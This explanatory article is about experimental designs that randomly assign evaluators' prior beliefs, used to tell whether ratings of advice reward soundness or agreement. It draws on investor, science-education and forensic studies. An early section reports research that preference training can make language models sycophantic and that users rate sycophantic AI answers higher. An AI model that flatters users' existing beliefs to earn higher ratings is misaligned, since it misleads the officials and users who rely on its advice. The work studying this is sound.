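# Randomly Assigning Evaluators' Prior Beliefs to Separate Agreement from Truth-Tracking

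## Why is it hard to tell whether evaluators reward sound advice or welcome advice?

Randomly assigning prior beliefs is an experimental method for finding out why people rate advice the way they do. The experimenter randomly assigns what evaluators believe about a question, by giving them a briefing, planting a piece of evidence or changing how the question is framed, and then asks them to rate advice on that question. The method exists because people tend to rate advice higher when it matches what they already think. The obvious way to measure this tendency, comparing people who agree with the advice to people who don't, usually produces the wrong number.

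Suppose an official who favours licensing developers of the largest AI models asks an AI system whether to require it. The system recommends licensing, and she scores the advice eight out of ten. She may have given that score because the reasoning was good or because the advice was what she wanted to hear. Waiting won't show whether the advice was sound, because if the government introduces licences, nobody can observe how the same country would have fared without them over the same years.

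Officials consult AI systems in this way. In a Penta Group survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff, 27% said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% a year earlier, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026). When critics objected to South Korean president Lee Jae-myung inviting two investigative bodies to a Cabinet meeting, he posted in rebuttal that he had checked with Google's Gemini, according to The Business Times' *AI won't replace the president. It might govern our decisions*. Readers of such a post can't tell whether he would have mentioned Gemini if it had sided with the critics.

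People who build advice systems rely on ratings too. In *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (2026), five subject experts scored each of 240 machine-written policy recommendations from 1 to 3. They saw the evidence and a human-written recommendation alongside each one. Such a comparison can show how close the machine came to a human author, but not whether either recommendation would have worked.

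Ratings also shape language models, because developers commonly train them on human preferences between answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically that if agreeing with mistaken users earns a higher average reward than correcting them, even light training on that reward makes a model agree with them more often. The paper counts only agreement with a *false* belief as sycophancy, so its definition can't be applied to the licensing question, where nobody knows which beliefs are false.

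An evaluator's *prior* is what she believes about the matter before she reads the advice. The *agreement effect* is how much her rating of the same advice changes because it matches her prior. Koehler (1993) used the term in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* for scientists' tendency to judge research reports to be better when the reports agreed with their beliefs. *Truth-tracking* is the degree to which ratings are higher for sound advice than for unsound advice, and *ground truth* is an independent record of which advice is correct. An evaluator can show both tendencies strongly, since she may reliably recognise good advice and still rate advice higher when it matches her prior.

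To isolate the effect of agreement, a study has to vary evaluators' beliefs while keeping the advice the same. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic AI responses about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones. But the responses themselves were different, so the 9% could partly reflect other differences between them.

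### A trial with investors

Investment advice illustrates the difficulty well because researchers have at least a fair idea of which advice is sound. In *Financial Advice and Investor Beliefs*, Schoar and Sun (2025) ran a randomised trial at laboratories at MIT and Harvard between June and November 2012. They recruited through Boston-area employers, Craigslist and university mailing lists, and offered a chance at a $3,000 prize. Their tables cover 501 people, 82% of them with a college degree.

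Each participant watched a randomly assigned video of four to six minutes in which an actor, playing a financial adviser, recommended one of two strategies. The passive strategy is to buy cheap index funds that follow the market. The active strategy is to pay fund managers to pick stocks and time their purchases. In a short summary of the trial, also called *Financial Advice and Investor Beliefs*, Schoar and Sun write that most academic research favours passive strategies for ordinary investors with limited time and expertise. The passive video can therefore stand in for sound advice, though the research supports a conclusion about investors in general, not about each participant.

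To measure priors, the researchers asked everyone before the video to rank seven components of an investment strategy by importance. Participants gained a point for placing diversification among the top three and lost a point for placing it among the bottom three. Minimising fees was scored the same way, while picking good stocks and timing the market were scored the opposite way. Scores ran from −4 to +4. The 248 people who scored above zero were classed as "pro-passive" and the other 253 as "pro-active". These beliefs were *held priors*, which people already have from experience, knowledge or allegiance, rather than priors assigned at random.

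After the video, participants rated their agreement with the recommendation on a scale from 1 to 9. Advice that matched the prior scored 0.64 points higher than advice that contradicted it, a bit more than a third of a standard deviation. This question is an awkward measure of perceived quality because it asks directly about agreement. When participants rated how convincing the advice was, the gap was 0.49. The passive video also scored 0.64 points higher than the active one, whatever the viewer believed.

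The first 0.64 can't simply be called the agreement effect, because people who believe in passive investing also tend to know more about money. On an eight-question test covering topics such as compound interest, bond prices and fund fees, each extra correct answer went with a pro-passive score 0.21 points higher. The pro-passive group averaged about 5.3 correct answers and the pro-active group about 4.6. In slides for a talk of the same title (2025), Schoar acknowledges the correlation and adds that every level of knowledge occurs in both groups.

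Comparing the four combinations of belief and video shows the problem. The table gives ratings for participants with average confidence in their own financial knowledge, adjusted for which actor appeared. Each rating is relative to the ratings from pro-active participants who watched the active video.

| Prior | Active video | Passive video |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-active | 0 (reference) | −0.02 |
| Pro-passive | −0.72 | +0.55 |

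One possible explanation for these numbers is that all viewers give the passive video about 0.6 points for being better advice and add about 0.6 to whichever video they agree with. For pro-active viewers the two amounts would cancel, which would explain why they rated the videos almost identically. For pro-passive viewers they would add up to roughly the 1.27 difference.

The same difference could arise even if nobody adds anything for agreement. Pro-passive people may know more about investing, so that they can tell the better video from the worse one and pro-active people can't. That would also produce a difference of 1.27 in the first group and roughly nothing in the second. Schoar seems to favour something like this explanation for the well-informed participants, and concludes in her slides that "They know what they know".

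Splitting the sample by test score doesn't fully resolve the ambiguity. Among people with at least six correct answers, advice that contradicted their beliefs lost 1.20 points. Among the rest, it lost 0.21 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This difference could appear whether well-informed people are more attached to their beliefs or better at spotting bad advice.

There is probably a real agreement effect, because two further results count against a version of the second story in which test scores explain everything. Schoar and Sun ran an analysis that allowed for high and low scorers reacting differently to each video, and their estimates for the four groups still imply a gap of about 0.60. High scorers who believed in active investing also showed no preference for the passive video, while those who believed in passive investing rated it almost two points above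 the active one.

Its size remains unclear because the test measures general financial literacy. Someone can get seven answers right without having seen the evidence on whether stock-pickers beat the market. Knowledge of that evidence is the relevant knowledge for these videos, but it is very nearly the same thing as the prior. A researcher therefore can't hold it constant while letting the prior vary, even with a longer questionnaire.

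### What the raw gap contains

Schoar and Sun's sample happened to split almost evenly between the two beliefs, so advice that agreed with participants' beliefs was sound about as often as advice that disagreed with them. A panel of policy experts may well not split evenly. If the experts are competent, most of them hold the correct belief, so the advice they agree with is better on average. This distorts the comparison between advice they agree with and advice they don't, even if all the evaluators are equally good at judging advice.

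An invented example shows by how much. Suppose that every evaluator rates advice by the same rule:

$$\text{rating} = 5 + 2 \times (\text{advice is sound}) + 1 \times (\text{advice agrees with the prior})$$

Each bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 if false. The agreement effect is 1 by construction, and the soundness effect is 2 points.

Suppose that the question has two possible answers, that the advice is sound half the time, and that evaluators' priors are right 70% of the time, whichever answer the advice gives. Evaluators whose priors are right agree with the advice exactly when it is sound, and the rest agree exactly when it is unsound. A hundred ratings then divide as follows.

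| Advice | Evaluator's prior | Advice agrees? | Ratings out of 100 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Right | Yes | 35 | 8 |
| Sound | Wrong | No | 15 | 7 |
| Unsound | Wrong | Yes | 15 | 6 |
| Unsound | Right | No | 35 | 5 |

Of the 50 cases in which the advice agrees, 35 involve sound advice, or 70%. Of the 50 in which it disagrees, 15 do, or 30%. The average score is 7.4 when the advice agrees and 5.6 when it disagrees, so the raw gap is

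$$1 + 2 \times (0.7 - 0.3) = 1.8$$

although the agreement effect is only 1. The other 0.8 arises because the evaluators were mostly right and gave sound advice its due.

More generally, if priors are right with probability $q$, the raw gap under this rule is $1 + 2(2q - 1)$. It equals the agreement effect only at $q = 0.5$, where priors are no better than chance. At $q = 0.9$ it reaches 2.6. A panel whose priors are right only a quarter of the time has a raw gap of zero, so it would look impartial even though it adds a full point for agreement every time. Better-informed evaluators appear more biased, so using the raw gap to choose evaluators could penalize them for being well informed.

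Using the gap to correct ratings would also do damage. If the official's ministry ran such a panel and found the gap of 1.8, it might subtract that amount from every rating in which the advice matched the evaluator's prior. Sound advice that agreed would drop from 8 to 6.2, while equally sound advice that disagreed would stay at 7. Subtracting 1 would have put both at 7. The other 0.8 points reflected knowledge, so by removing them the ministry would mark good advice down because a competent person had already reached the same conclusion.

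If the ministry knew which advice was sound, it could avoid the mistake by comparing welcome with unwelcome advice separately for sound advice (8 against 7) and unsound advice (6 against 5). The difference is 1 each time. Without that knowledge, it has only the two averages, 7.4 and 5.6, which very different panels could have produced. Evaluators whose priors were right 70% of the time would produce the same averages if they scored sound advice at 8.75 and unsound advice at 4.25, adding nothing for agreement. So would evaluators with an agreement effect of 1.8 whose priors were no better than chance. More ratings of the same kind would make the two averages more precise but wouldn't help the ministry choose between these explanations.

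The remedy is to assign evaluators' prior beliefs at random. If a coin toss determines which belief an evaluator forms before reading the advice, evaluators who agree with the advice are on average no better informed than those who disagree. Given some assumptions about how the belief was produced, the difference between the two groups' ratings of the same advice is then the effect of agreement.

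## What does assigning beliefs at random measure, and what must be assumed?

A ministry studying its panel of evaluators can randomise the advice they read, whether that advice is correct, or what they believe before reading it. These experiments measure different things, and the invented scoring rule from the licensing example shows how much their results can differ. Under that rule, an evaluator gives every memo 5 points, plus 2 if it is sound and another 1 if it agrees with her prior.

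Schoar and Sun randomised the advice, so their trial compares the two videos fairly, but the investors kept whatever priors they had arrived with. Suppose the ministry does the same and sends each evaluator one of two opposing memos at random, only one of which is sound. Evaluators whose priors are right, who make up 70% of the panel, score the memo they agree with 3 points above the one they disagree with (8 against 5). Evaluators whose priors are wrong score the memo they agree with 1 point lower (6 against 7). The average gap is

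$$0.7 \times 3 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 1.8$$

which is the same inflated figure as before. Chance decided who read which memo, but it didn't decide who held which belief.

Another option is to randomise correctness. A researcher might take a set of sound memos and insert a mistake into the reasoning of a random half, leaving the recommendations unchanged. The evaluators would score the intact memos 2 points higher, and this difference would measure truth-tracking alone. If she made memos wrong by reversing their recommendations instead, the difference would be 2.4 points, because most evaluators hold the correct belief and would also mark the reversed memos down for disagreeing with them. Neither design would show how the same evaluators would have scored the memos if they had held a different belief.

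To learn that, she has to change what they believe. She writes two *briefings*, materials that evaluators read before the rating and that are meant to give them a prior. One argues that licensing works and the other that it fails. She tosses a coin to decide which briefing each evaluator gets, and then everyone rates the same memo. Because these *induced priors* are assigned by chance, differences in knowledge can't explain a systematic gap between the two groups' ratings.

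Economists already use this approach widely, mostly to study decisions rather than ratings. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023) surveys applications from macroeconomics to health. The experiments are useful where researchers can't change the facts themselves. For example, Haaland and colleagues point out that researchers can't randomise how much an education pays, but they can change how much students think it pays. In one of the experiments surveyed, Roth and Wohlfart showed US households different professional forecasts of the chance of a recession. A rise of 10 percentage points in the perceived chance reduced households' planned consumption growth by 13% of a standard deviation. The same design would measure an agreement effect if participants rated a memo instead of reporting their spending plans.

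### Reading the four cells

Suppose for now that every evaluator believes her briefing. Half the memos are sound, and half the readers of each memo get a briefing that supports it. A hundred ratings then divide into four groups of 25, with these scores.

| | Briefing supports the memo | Briefing opposes the memo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound memo | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Unsound memo | 6 | 5 | 1 |
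| Difference | 2 | 2 | |

Comparing scores across each row gives an agreement effect of 1, and comparing them down each column gives a truth-tracking effect of 2. The average score is 7 when the briefing supports the memo and 6 when the briefing opposes it, so the simple difference between welcome and unwelcome advice now also gives the correct agreement effect.

The ministry can calculate the agreement effect without knowing which row a memo belongs in. Everyone rates the same memo, so its quality adds the same amount to both averages and cancels when the ministry subtracts one from the other. The mix of memos doesn't matter either. If nine in ten were sound, the averages would be 7.8 and 6.8, still 1 apart. This makes the method attractive for questions like licensing.

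Measuring truth-tracking requires ground truth, because the ministry has to know which memos give good advice before it can compare their ratings with those of the others. It could include some items of known quality, such as forecasts about events that have since happened or memos with planted errors. It would then have to assume that evaluators who recognise good advice on those items also recognise it on licensing. The agreement effect can't replace this measurement, because an evaluator who gives every memo a 6 without reading it has an agreement effect of zero but doesn't distinguish good advice from bad.

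Without ground truth, the ministry also can't tell whether agreement affects scores differently for sound and unsound memos. Suppose evaluators add half a point for agreement when a memo is sound and 1.5 points when it is unsound, perhaps because they scrutinise welcome arguments less closely. The average over equal numbers of both is still 1 point, but it would change if the share of sound memos changed.

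The even split between the four groups needs planning. A researcher may find it easier to write briefings that point to the correct answer, since there is more honest material for them. If 70% of her briefings do, then 70% of the memos that match a briefing are sound, and the plain gap goes back up to 1.8. *Counterbalancing* prevents this by giving opposite briefings equally often for each item, so that the briefing carries no information about which advice is sound.

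### When a briefing changes only some minds

Evaluators don't always believe what they read. *Uptake* is how far a briefing moves their beliefs, and researchers measure it with a *manipulation check*, usually a question about the belief. Suppose 20% of evaluators agree with a memo after a briefing that opposes it, and 80% agree after a briefing that supports it. If the memo is sound, the first group's average score is 7.2 and the second group's is 7.8.

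The difference of 0.6 understates the agreement effect, because switching the briefing changes the belief of only 60 evaluators in every hundred. Dividing by that share corrects for it:

$$\frac{7.8 - 7.2}{0.80 - 0.20} = \frac{0.6}{0.6} = 1$$

Statisticians call this an *instrumental-variable estimate*. The briefing is the instrument, which means that it shifts beliefs in a way that chance alone controls.

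The instrumental-variable estimate keeps evaluators in the group that the coin toss put them in, even if the briefing didn't persuade them. Ignoring the briefings and comparing evaluators who say they agree with the memo to those who say they don't would bring back the original problem, because the people who resist a briefing aren't a random selection. Someone who reads a persuasive case against licensing and still favours it may well know a lot about licensing.

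However, the estimate doesn't measure how agreement affects those people's ratings. In the example, 20 evaluators in every hundred agree with the memo and 20 disagree with it, whichever briefing they read. Their ratings are the same on average in both groups, so they cancel out. If these 40 people would each add 2 points for agreement, while the 60 persuadable people add 1, the true average is 1.4, but the calculation still gives 1. No amount of data from persuadable evaluators can show by itself whether the result also holds for the convictions that people bring with them.

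The calculation also assumes that the briefing moves nobody's belief in the opposite direction. An evaluator who distrusts AI companies might read a company's case against licensing and end up favouring licensing more. Suppose that 70 evaluators in every hundred follow the briefing, 10 do the opposite and the rest don't move. The manipulation check would still show a shift from 20% to 80%. If the followers add 1 point for agreement and the contrarians add 3, the difference in ratings is 0.7 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.4, and the estimate is 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67, which is smaller than the effect for either the followers or the contrarians.

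Vilfort and Zhang (2023) analyse this problem in *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments*. (TSLS, or two-stage least squares, is the usual procedure for instrumental-variable estimates.) In their example, researchers tell households about unemployment to change their inflation expectations. Some people think high unemployment means low inflation and others think the opposite, so the same figure pushes their expectations in opposite directions. A briefing about AI policy could easily have this flaw if it relies on a fact that readers interpret according to their politics. Asking a small group for their beliefs before and after each briefing should show how common such reactions are.

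### When beliefs come in degrees

Most people believe a proposition to some degree rather than fully accepting or rejecting it. An evaluator may think there is a 40% chance that licensing would reduce serious accidents, and a briefing may raise that to 55%. The same formula still works, but the denominator is now the difference in average belief between the two groups, so the result is the change in rating per percentage point of belief.

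This changes who counts. Where beliefs are all-or-nothing, everyone the briefing moves counts equally. Where they are graded, the formula gives each person a weight proportional to how far the choice of briefing moves her. Imagine a panel with equal numbers of specialists and generalists:

| | Difference in belief between briefings | Effect on rating per percentage point | Difference in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
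| Specialists | 10 points | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| Generalists | 50 points | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The average effect across the panel is 0.025 per percentage point. The instrumental-variable estimate is lower, at (0.4 + 0.5) / (10 + 50) = 0.015, because it weights the generalists five times as heavily as the specialists.

This pattern may be common. Balla-Elliott (2023), in *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments*, reanalysed six published studies and found that in five of them, the people whose beliefs moved least were those whose behaviour depended most on them. The usual methods therefore understated the average effect in those five. In a study of how expected earnings affect students' choice of subject, the standard estimate was 0.32 and his was 0.87. In a study of firms' growth expectations and their hiring, the figures were 0.47 and 1.79. The exception was a study of protest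 participation, where the estimate fell from 0.68 to 0.18, though both numbers were imprecise.

Balla-Elliott suggests that people look into a question beforehand when the answer matters to their decisions. A homeowner who is about to refinance has probably already studied house prices, so one more forecast won't change her beliefs much. Policy experts might likewise be hard to persuade, and also quick to mark down advice that contradicts them. None of the six studies involved rating advice, so this is a guess. If it is right, a standard analysis would make an expert panel look more even-handed than it is.

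His alternative method starts from a simple model of how people update:

$$\text{new belief} = \text{old belief} + \alpha \times (\text{figure in the briefing} - \text{old belief})$$

The number α is the person's *learning rate*. Someone who starts at 30%, reads a figure of 70% and ends at 40% has moved a quarter of the way, so her α is 0.25. The method compares people with similar learning rates who saw different figures, estimates the effect for each such group and takes a plain average over people. This form of the method requires a numerical briefing, a measure of belief before and after it, and the assumption that the updating model is correct. It gives more weight to stubborn experts, but it leaves out people whose beliefs don't move at all, because their α is zero and the effect can't be estimated for them.

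### Opposite briefings or no briefing

Giving one briefing to half the panel and none to the other half takes less effort than writing two briefings, but it makes the analysis harder because the briefing can move evaluators in opposite directions. If it gives a 50% chance that licensing reduces accidents, evaluators who started at 20% will move up and those who started at 80% will move down. Almost everyone's belief will have changed, but the average may hardly move.

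Researchers deal with this by measuring beliefs first and accounting for the direction in which each person's belief should move. Vilfort and Zhang show that some common methods of doing this can give certain people negative weights, so that a positive effect on their behaviour lowers the estimate. For three of the outcomes in data on firms' growth expectations, methods that rule out negative weights produced estimates between a third and two-thirds as large as those from methods that allow them. Vilfort and Zhang couldn't prove that negative weights caused the difference, but they advise against using methods that allow them.

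Opposite briefings avoid the problem as long as evaluators find them equally credible. If the briefing in favour of licensing comes from a respected institute and the one against it comes from a lobbying firm, some readers may move towards licensing after reading either. Vilfort and Zhang recommend similar sources and the same style of presentation in both groups. Readers may also dismiss extreme briefings. The briefings should be honest as well, and a researcher can't always find two truthful ones that point in opposite directions.

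Haaland and colleagues give another reason to use two briefings. Reading any briefing makes people think about the topic, may make them more certain, and can irritate them if it contradicts their views. When both groups read one, these side effects should be similar and mostly cancel out. A group with no briefing is more useful for deciding whether to brief people at all.

### The exclusion assumption

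Dividing by uptake makes sense only if the briefing affects ratings solely by changing the prior. This is the *exclusion assumption*. In Vilfort and Zhang's formal version, a person with a given belief would respond the same way whichever group she was in. They note that emotions don't necessarily violate the assumption. If an alarming briefing leads an evaluator to overestimate the risk of accidents, it still affects her ratings through her belief. The assumption fails if the briefing puts her in a bad mood and she scores everything more harshly as a result.

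Random assignment can't guarantee this assumption, and a larger panel doesn't help. The bias from a violation grows as uptake falls. Suppose evaluators, for some reason unrelated to what they believe, add 0.15 points to memos that match their briefing. The estimate should be 1, but it becomes (0.6 + 0.15) / 0.6 = 1.25 with uptake of 60 percentage points and (0.2 + 0.15) / 0.2 = 1.75 with uptake of 20 points.

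#### Guessing what the researcher wants

An evaluator who has just read two pages in favour of licensing may suspect that she is supposed to like the memo that recommends it. If she raises her score to be helpful, the increase is a *demand effect*, a change in answers caused by participants' guesses about what the experimenter wants.

*Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) measured the size of demand effects by deliberately creating them. In seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants, the researchers told some people that they were expected to do more of something, such as working or investing, than they normally would, and told others that they were expected to do less. Responses to these messages averaged about 0.13 standard deviations over 11 tasks. When the researchers said that participants would be doing them a favour by complying,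 the average response was 0.6 standard deviations.

De Quidt and colleagues call the first figure modest, and for many experiments it is, but it may not be negligible here. The gap between welcome and unwelcome advice in Schoar and Sun's trial was just over a third of a standard deviation, so a demand effect of 0.13 would account for roughly a third of a gap that size. However, De Quidt and colleagues explicitly told participants what the researchers expected, and an ordinary briefing gives a much vaguer hint.

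Mummolo and Peterson (2018) found more reassuring evidence in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*. They repeated five well-known political science experiments with over 12,000 respondents and told some of them the hypothesis. In an experiment on news choice, they told one group that people would probably prefer outlets friendly to their own party and told another group the reverse. This didn't detectably change the results. Even a 25-cent bonus for confirming the hypothesis had no consistent effect.

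Part of the explanation is that many respondents weren't paying attention. In the experiments with opposite hypotheses, stating the hypothesis raised the share who could later identify it by only 10 to 22 percentage points. Mummolo and Peterson reasonably treat this inattention as part of what protects online surveys from demand effects. It might not protect a study of a dozen policy specialists who know the researchers and read every page. Still, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) reviews the general evidence and concludes that good design is normally sufficient.

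The ministry can use both techniques. It could tell a random third of the panel that it expects higher scores for memos that match the briefing, tell another third that it expects lower scores, and tell the rest nothing. If the agreement effect is 1.1 under the first instruction and 0.9 under the second, the effect without experimenter demand should lie between them. This assumes that evaluators want to comply with the instruction rather than defy it, and that the instruction influences them more than any hint in the briefing. Comparing either group with the evaluators who were told nothing also shows whether knowing the hypothesis affects this panel's scores.

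Another precaution is to hide the connection between the briefing and the rating. Haaland and colleagues describe follow-up surveys that look like separate studies, with a different consent form and some unrelated questions at the start. But beliefs fade before the follow-up. In Roth and Wohlfart's experiment, the learning rate was 0.32 immediately after the forecast and 0.13 two weeks later, so a delay that long could remove more than half of the briefing's effect on beliefs.

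Demand effects can also distort the manipulation check. Suppose that switching the briefing really changes the beliefs of 30 of every 100 evaluators, but another 30 repeat the briefing's conclusion because they think the researcher wants to hear it. If the difference in ratings is 0.3, the estimate is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, when it should be 0.3/0.3 = 1. Researchers can guard against this by asking about the belief indirectly, for example by letting evaluators bet small sums on a related outcome. They can also measure uptake in a separate random group that reads the briefings but never sees the memos, which at least keeps the belief question from alerting the people who do the rating.

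#### Directing attention to particular flaws

A briefing can teach evaluators something that helps them judge the memo. Suppose the briefing against licensing explains that developers could avoid a licence by training their models abroad, but the memo in favour of licensing never mentions this. Evaluators who read that briefing may mark the memo down because they spotted a real gap, not because they disagree with it. Someone who favoured licensing but knew about the loophole would do the same.

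The researcher can reduce this problem by briefing people on a conclusion, such as the majority view of a group of experts, and leaving out arguments that bear on the memo's details. Such briefings may persuade fewer people, which lowers uptake. She can also ask evaluators to list the memo's weaknesses. If those who read the briefing against licensing keep mentioning foreign training and the others never do, the briefing has probably changed what they know as well as their position on licensing.

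A briefing's general effects on care or mood are easier to handle, provided that evaluators rate memos on both sides of the question. Suppose agreement raises ratings by 1 point, but the briefing in favour of licensing is alarming and makes its readers 0.4 points harsher about everything. The gap between evaluators who agree and those who disagree then shrinks to 0.6 for the memo that recommends licensing and grows to 1.4 for the memo that opposes it. The average of the two gaps is still 1, the correct value. A researcher who used only one of the memos could not detect the distortion.

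#### Losing trust in the experiment

An evaluator who finds her briefing implausible may start to doubt everything else she is given. This is more likely when the briefing contradicts what she already knows, so on a panel that mostly favours licensing, the briefing against it will cause more suspicion. Suspicious evaluators might score all memos lower or stop making an effort.

To detect this, the researcher can include a memo on an unrelated subject, such as hospital parking, and compare its scores between the two groups. The briefing shouldn't have changed anyone's prior about parking, so a difference suggests that it changed something else. Haaland and colleagues also recommend asking at the end how credible people found the information. The researcher can use the answers to compare the two briefings, but excluding everyone who didn't find their briefing credible would undo the randomisation,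 because different kinds of people would drop out of each group.

An evaluator may lose trust in the memo's author *because* the memo contradicts what she now believes. Her prior causes that reaction, so it is part of the agreement effect and not a violation, whether or not it is reasonable.

#### Treating the briefing as a clue

Failed counterbalancing affects how evaluators rate as well as the calculation. If a panel rates 40 memos and notices that the briefings usually point to the right answer, its members may start scoring by the briefing instead of forming a view. The researcher can check the counterbalancing on the items with ground truth, where each briefing should point to the correct answer half the time. She can also compare early ratings with late ones to see whether the evaluators changed how they score.

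With full counterbalancing, evaluators who already know some of the answers may notice that the briefings are no more accurate than chance and stop believing them. Giving each person only a few items makes this less likely but requires recruiting more people.

#### Changing neighbouring beliefs

When people change one belief, they usually change others too. Haaland and colleagues report a study in which information about inflation also changed people's expectations of economic growth. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) discusses the related problem that when a survey varies one detail of a hypothetical scenario, readers may infer other details from it. An evaluator who reads in a briefing that licensing works might likewise conclude that governments are competent, and might then give higher scores to any memo that proposes government action.

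The researcher can ask evaluators about a few related beliefs after the briefing to see whether those changed too. If their confidence in government has changed as much as their confidence in licensing, she can't attribute the whole change in ratings to their beliefs about licensing. She could also write a second pair of briefings, one for licensing and one against, that argue on other grounds, such as the record of private standards bodies, and see whether the estimate stays about the same.

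None of these checks can prove that the exclusion assumption holds. A researcher who doubts it can still report the undivided difference of 0.6, which relies only on random assignment. This is how much reading one briefing rather than the other changes evaluators' scores on average, whatever the reason for the change.

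## What happened when people were given opposite beliefs and rated the same evidence?

Psychologists have run these experiments since at least the early 1990s, mostly with scientific findings and criminal evidence. Participants usually rate a piece of evidence instead of a recommendation, and the briefing can be as short as one sentence about a suspect.

### Beliefs taught from scratch

Researchers can control what people believe by choosing a subject on which they have no opinion yet. Koehler induced beliefs of differing strength in 297 advanced graduate students in the sciences, then asked them to judge the quality of research reports. The students rated reports that agreed with the induced belief higher than reports that disagreed, and the gap was larger among those with stronger beliefs. His other study used practising scientists who already disagreed with each other.

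The link with strength makes it less likely that the briefing worked in some way unrelated to belief, such as by putting readers in a bad mood. It doesn't rule out every such explanation, because a more forceful briefing may also give a stronger hint about what the researcher expects.

We can't tell from the ratings alone whether the students judged unwelcome reports harshly or welcome ones leniently. Kaplan (2009), in *Effect of Belief Bias on the Development of Undergraduate Students’ Reasoning*, writes that harsh criticism of unwelcome reports didn't account for the difference. In her summary of Koehler's explanation, scientists assume that a study was carried out correctly if they expected its result, and become sceptical if the result contradicts their beliefs.

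Kaplan's interviews with ten students who had taken a statistics course illustrate this scepticism. She showed them three studies. None of the students brought up experimental design when they discussed the studies of a heart drug and a diet, whose results they found believable. The third study reported evidence of extrasensory perception (ESP) when people concentrated on film clips but not on still pictures, and many students looked for flaws in it. Two who believed in ESP said that inexperienced participants might have diluted the results. One who doubted it objected that participants had chosen between only four pictures, and suggested 30.

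Kaplan calculates that with 30 pictures, a 6% success rate would have been as statistically significant as the published result. Some students said they would need to see rates between 45% and 95%, so 6% would probably not have persuaded them. The interviews illustrate Koehler's explanation but don't test it, because they included only ten people, whose prior beliefs were not randomly assigned.

#### Warm-blooded and cold-blooded dinosaurs

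In *The Theory-Ladenness of Data*, Brewer and Chinn (1994) gave people opposite briefings about whether dinosaurs were warm-blooded. They chose the question because undergraduates found either theory convincing when they read only about that one. The briefing for warm blood (1,303 words) included the argument that dinosaurs stood upright, as warm-blooded animals do. The briefing for cold blood (1,478 words) included the argument that a warm-blooded animal of that size could never have found enough food. A control group read only a 245-word explanation of the difference between warm- and cold-blooded animals.

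The 72 students, 24 in each group, then each read about one finding. Half read that dinosaur bones show a pattern of fast growth found only in warm-blooded animals. The other half read that dinosaur skulls show the imprint of a simple pineal system, a part of the brain that is larger and more complex in warm-blooded animals. Brewer and Chinn fully counterbalanced the briefings.

The experimenters also measured how strongly students believed the theory they had read about, which many later researchers didn't do. Before seeing the finding, students rated their belief in each theory from 0 to 10. Those who had read about warm blood favoured that theory by 5.5 points, and those who had read about cold blood favoured theirs by 5.9. The choice of briefing therefore moved the difference between the two ratings by 11.4 points out of a possible 20, a large effect for a few pages of text.

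Students then rated the finding from 0 ("false") to 10 ("true"):

| Relation of the finding to the briefing | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Briefing supported it | 8.0 |
| Control group | 7.8 |
| Briefing opposed it | 6.0 |

The gap in credibility ratings between the supportive and opposing briefings is 2 points. Brewer and Chinn's test statistic implies that ratings within a group had a standard deviation of about 2, so the gap is about one standard deviation, compared with a bit more than a third of one in Schoar and Sun's trial. With 24 people in each group, the true gap could easily be as small as 1 point or as large as 3. Dividing the gap by uptake, which was 11.4 points of belief, gives about 0.18 points of credibility per point of belief.

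Nearly all of the gap came from students who disbelieved unwelcome evidence. This fits Koehler's explanation, but the comparison with the control group is also uncertain by about a point in either direction, so agreement may have contributed to the gap too. A researcher who compared only the supportive briefing with no briefing would have found a difference of 0.2 and might have concluded that prior beliefs hardly matter.

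Brewer and Chinn also checked whether students had avoided the conflict by reinterpreting the finding. Their earlier work had listed seven responses to evidence against a theory, such as ignoring it, rejecting its methods or reinterpreting it to fit, and six of the seven let people keep the theory. Students rated how well the finding fitted the theory, and the average was 8.5 among those whose briefing it supported and 7.2 among those whose briefing it opposed. That difference wasn't statistically reliable. The students seem mostly to have understood what the finding implied but doubted the finding itself.

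Brewer and Chinn asked about the theories immediately before showing the finding, which may have made the purpose obvious and created a demand effect. But the gap is larger than the average response de Quidt and colleagues got even when they asked people to comply as a favour, so only an unusually strong demand effect could produce all of it.

The rating scale is a bigger weakness. Participants rated whether the finding was true, and someone who has just read good arguments for cold blood has some reason to think a finding in favour of warm blood is false, even if she admires the method behind it. Koehler's students rated quality, which is closer to what a ministry wants from a panel.

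### Professionals who hear about a confession

Forensic examiners have more training than students who have just read about dinosaurs, and their judgements can put people in prison. Researchers have tested them by adding a case detail that should be irrelevant to whether two samples match.

Dror and Charlton (2006) gave fingerprint examiners pairs of prints they had judged before. The researchers told them either that the suspect had confessed, implying a match, or that he had a verified alibi, implying no match. Stewart and Kukucka (2025) report in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* that the examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements.

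Only six examiners took part, so the percentage is based on a handful of changed judgements. Examiners also sometimes contradict themselves when nobody has told them anything new, so part of the 17% may be ordinary inconsistency. Because each examiner judged the same prints under both stories, differences in skill between examiners can't explain the changes. But the earlier judgement isn't ground truth, so a switch from "match" to "no match" shows that one answer was wrong without showing which.

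In a later experiment, Dror and colleagues (2012) used software that searches fingerprint databases and normally lists the most similar print first. The researchers shuffled the list before giving it to examiners, so chance decided which print appeared to be the closest match. The list order suggested an answer without any words or an invented confession. According to Stewart and Kukucka's summary, examiners spent more time on the print at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

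Studies across forensic work have found similar results. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025) cites a systematic review by Cooper and Meterko that counted 29 studies in 14 disciplines showing an influence of confirmation bias. We can't tell much about the size of the effect from a count of positive studies, and journals may be more willing to publish studies that find bias than studies that don't.

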